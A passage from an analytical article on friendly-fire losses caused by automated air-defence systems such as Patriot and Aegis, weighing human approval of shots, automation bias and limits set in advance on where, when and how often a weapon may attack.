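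| F/A-18F, 2024 | Navy investigation, heavily redacted | Tracking, matching of IFF replies, data link | That IFF was faulty and jets were still landing |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Official statement on friendly fire; press reports on who fired | Unknown | Perhaps a closer look |
| F-16, 2026 | Preliminary assessment | Unknown | Unknown |

### Would a tested machine do better?

One reading of these cases is that people make bad decisions even with time and training, so a well-tested machine might do better. The F-15 pilots of 1994 had eight minutes and saw the helicopters from a few hundred metres away. An article on the security site War on the Rocks calls human control an illusion that distracts from other ways of making military AI safe. It argues that having a human in the loop is sometimes worse than having none, for example when a ship's defences have to respond at superhuman speed.

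The cases give this view some support, because the enemy flew none of the types of aircraft that were lost. A machine that attacked only after positively recognising an enemy type should have spared them all, provided that its recognition worked. That is a significant condition, because Patriot positively classified the Tornado as a missile.

Mistaking a manned jet for a missile also weakens the case for delegating attacks on targets with nobody aboard. The Tornado's attackers, the Gettysburg's crew and the crew of the battery that killed the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 all believed they were shooting at a missile. The American exemption for supervised defence against materiel would cover most such shots if a machine took them. But the exemption assumes that the weapon can tell a missile from a manned jet, which the people firing did not do in these three cases.

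Testing also matters, and *Machine Failing* gives reasons to doubt that it is done well. Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in exercises before the war, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. American auditors found in 1988 that crews testing Aegis could guess the direction and timing of the simulated attacks. The study attributes these problems to a development process in which contractors fixed the requirements early and soldiers tried the system only when it was too late to change the design. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis in the 1970s, argued in vain for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, which could have helped the Vincennes crew in 1988.

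One advantage of software is that engineers can correct a known fault on every ship. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers, and it has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis, according to TWZ. But the fault was widespread because the ships shared the same software, and it received this much attention only after a jet was lost.

### Approving what nobody can check

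Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, read the Patriot cases the other way. They think the operators failed because automation had left them with a job that people cannot do well. Their research catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined human control in detail in four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They call such control "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex. Second, each software upgrade has moved a little more of the work to the machine, so armed forces have come to accept a much smaller human role without openly choosing it.

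According to Hawley, crew members who used to find and follow targets now watch a computer do it, lose practice, and have to take over when something strange occurs. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Before 2003 the Army had cut both training and crew experience because it trusted the automation. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American law required human control over such weapons throughout, but he says officials thought "a warm body" at the controls was enough.

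Training can reduce automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer too readily, but only up to a point. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interface design contributes to this bias even among highly trained pilots. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

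Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and can question the system's choices and call off an attack. The officer who ordered the launchers readied in 2003 did not meet the first of these conditions, and the Gettysburg's captain probably met none of them. A pilot with six drone wingmen might also struggle to meet them, because each drone would build its own picture of the situation from sensor data that the pilot has no time to examine.

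Bode and Watts chose their four systems because those systems had failed, so their cases cannot show how often operators catch mistakes, which is the value of *c*. The Black Hawks also fit their explanation badly, since the pilots identified the helicopters as Hinds by eye, not from a computer. Hawley himself thinks automation is necessary against a mass ballistic missile attack, where people who insisted on checking each shot would be overwhelmed.

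If operators cannot check anything, their approval protects nobody, and removing it would do little harm in the short term. Bode and Watts conclude instead that forces should not use weapons in a way that leaves operators unable to check. On both views a hurried approval adds little, but they differ on whether the shot is worth taking without a better one. That depends on whether there is an alternative to shooting, which a wingman often has and a ship under missile attack does not.

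### A minute in the air and hours on the ground

The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute, and Patriot operators in automatic mode may have only seconds to stop a launch. A pilot controlling a wingman may have a little longer, depending on how fast the other aircraft is closing. In a minute, a person can read a display and perhaps make one radio call, which is enough to approve a shot but seldom enough to learn anything new about the target, so the approval mostly repeats the machine's assessment.

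Many ground strikes leave more time to check a target than a long-range air battle does. American air forces usually plan their missions on a cycle of about three days, so an analyst who doubts a target can ask for a new satellite image or consult another agency. Such a check could be independent of the computer that proposed the target, so human approval could add more than it does in the air. But extra time helps only if somebody looks for contrary evidence and passes it on, as the strikes in Kabul and Minab showed.

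Ground attack can be as hurried as air combat. The F-16 pilot who destroyed the Patriot battery in 2003 was reacting to a radar that had locked on to him, and had no time to ask whose it was. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that people usually approve the attacks of loitering munitions, some of which use AI to help recognise targets, but that these weapons could attack without approval. An operator who has a few seconds of shaky video before a drone hits a moving vehicle is not much better placed to check the target than a Patriot crew. By contrast, a lone intruding aircraft in peacetime may leave time for a fighter to fly alongside and for officials to consult a prime minister. Human approval adds most when people have time to investigate the target, which is more common in attacks on the ground.

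### Limits set in advance

A commander can also exercise control before the fighting starts, by limiting where, for how long and how many times a machine may attack, and what kinds of target it may hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, suggest that governments spend less effort defining autonomy and more deciding what kinds and levels of human control each weapon needs. Limits set in advance suit air combat because a commander can choose them without time pressure. Bode and Watts accept that air-defence systems already work within limits on what, where and when they attack, but consider control at the moment of use decisive, because aircraft were lost despite those limits.

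Their objection is right about some of the errors. The Black Hawks were inside the area where the F-15s were meant to patrol, so a boundary around the zone would not have saved them. A ban on firing near the Truman's landing route would have protected the Super Hornets, but a cruise missile aimed at the carrier could have come the same way.

A time limit reduces the number of friendly aircraft a machine encounters while it has permission to attack. Suppose five friendly aircraft an hour pass through a wingman's radar coverage and its software mislabels one in 500 as hostile. A four-hour permission then carries about a 4 per cent risk of firing on a friend, and a ten-minute permission about 0.2 per cent. If enemy aircraft arrive at random, though, the shorter permission also rules out most chances to attack them. A short permission is much more useful when the commander knows roughly when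 the enemy will arrive.

Limits on the type of target depend on correct classification. An order to attack only missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because Patriot had misclassified it as a missile. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq actually had, might have saved it, and people could have written them months before the war. Of these cases, this is probably the clearest example of one where control in advance would have done more to prevent the error than approval by a second lieutenant with one minute to decide.

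A limit on the number of shots cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent a second. If the Gettysburg had needed fresh permission from outside the ship after its first launch, it would probably not have fired at the second jet. In Kuwait, the same rule might have saved two of the three F-15Es, if the press reports are right. Against a salvo of real missiles, waiting for permission could get the defenders killed. The rule would suit an attacking wingman better than a ship, and it would do less to protect airliners, because one mistake may kill hundreds of people.

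| Limit | Error it might have prevented | Error it would probably not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The shots at jets approaching the Truman | The attack on the Black Hawks inside the patrol zone |
| Time | A launch after the expected raid had ended | A mistake during the raid itself |
| Type of target | The Tornado, with criteria specific to Iraq | The F/A-18 in 2003, because the false track looked like a permitted target |
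| Number of shots | The second launch by the Gettysburg; perhaps two of the F-15E losses | The first shot in any of the cases |

Another useful limit would be for software to withdraw a machine's permission to attack, and alert the crew to the fault, whenever its IFF or data link failed a regular test. On the Gettysburg, this would at least have made the new shift aware of the fault. However, an enemy could then stop the weapon from attacking by jamming its data link.

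Limits set in advance also go out of date, and they do so faster in the air. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis responded earlier than expected and commanders reassigned jets to defend the ships. Some units had not received the air-defence plan even before that. A friendly aircraft at 900 kilometres per hour covers 15 kilometres in a minute, so a line on a map separates it from a target only briefly. Infantry on foot cover less than 100 metres in that time, and an area that commanders have confirmed is clear of their own troops can stay clear of them for hours. A limit that protects friendly soldiers may not protect civilians in the same area.
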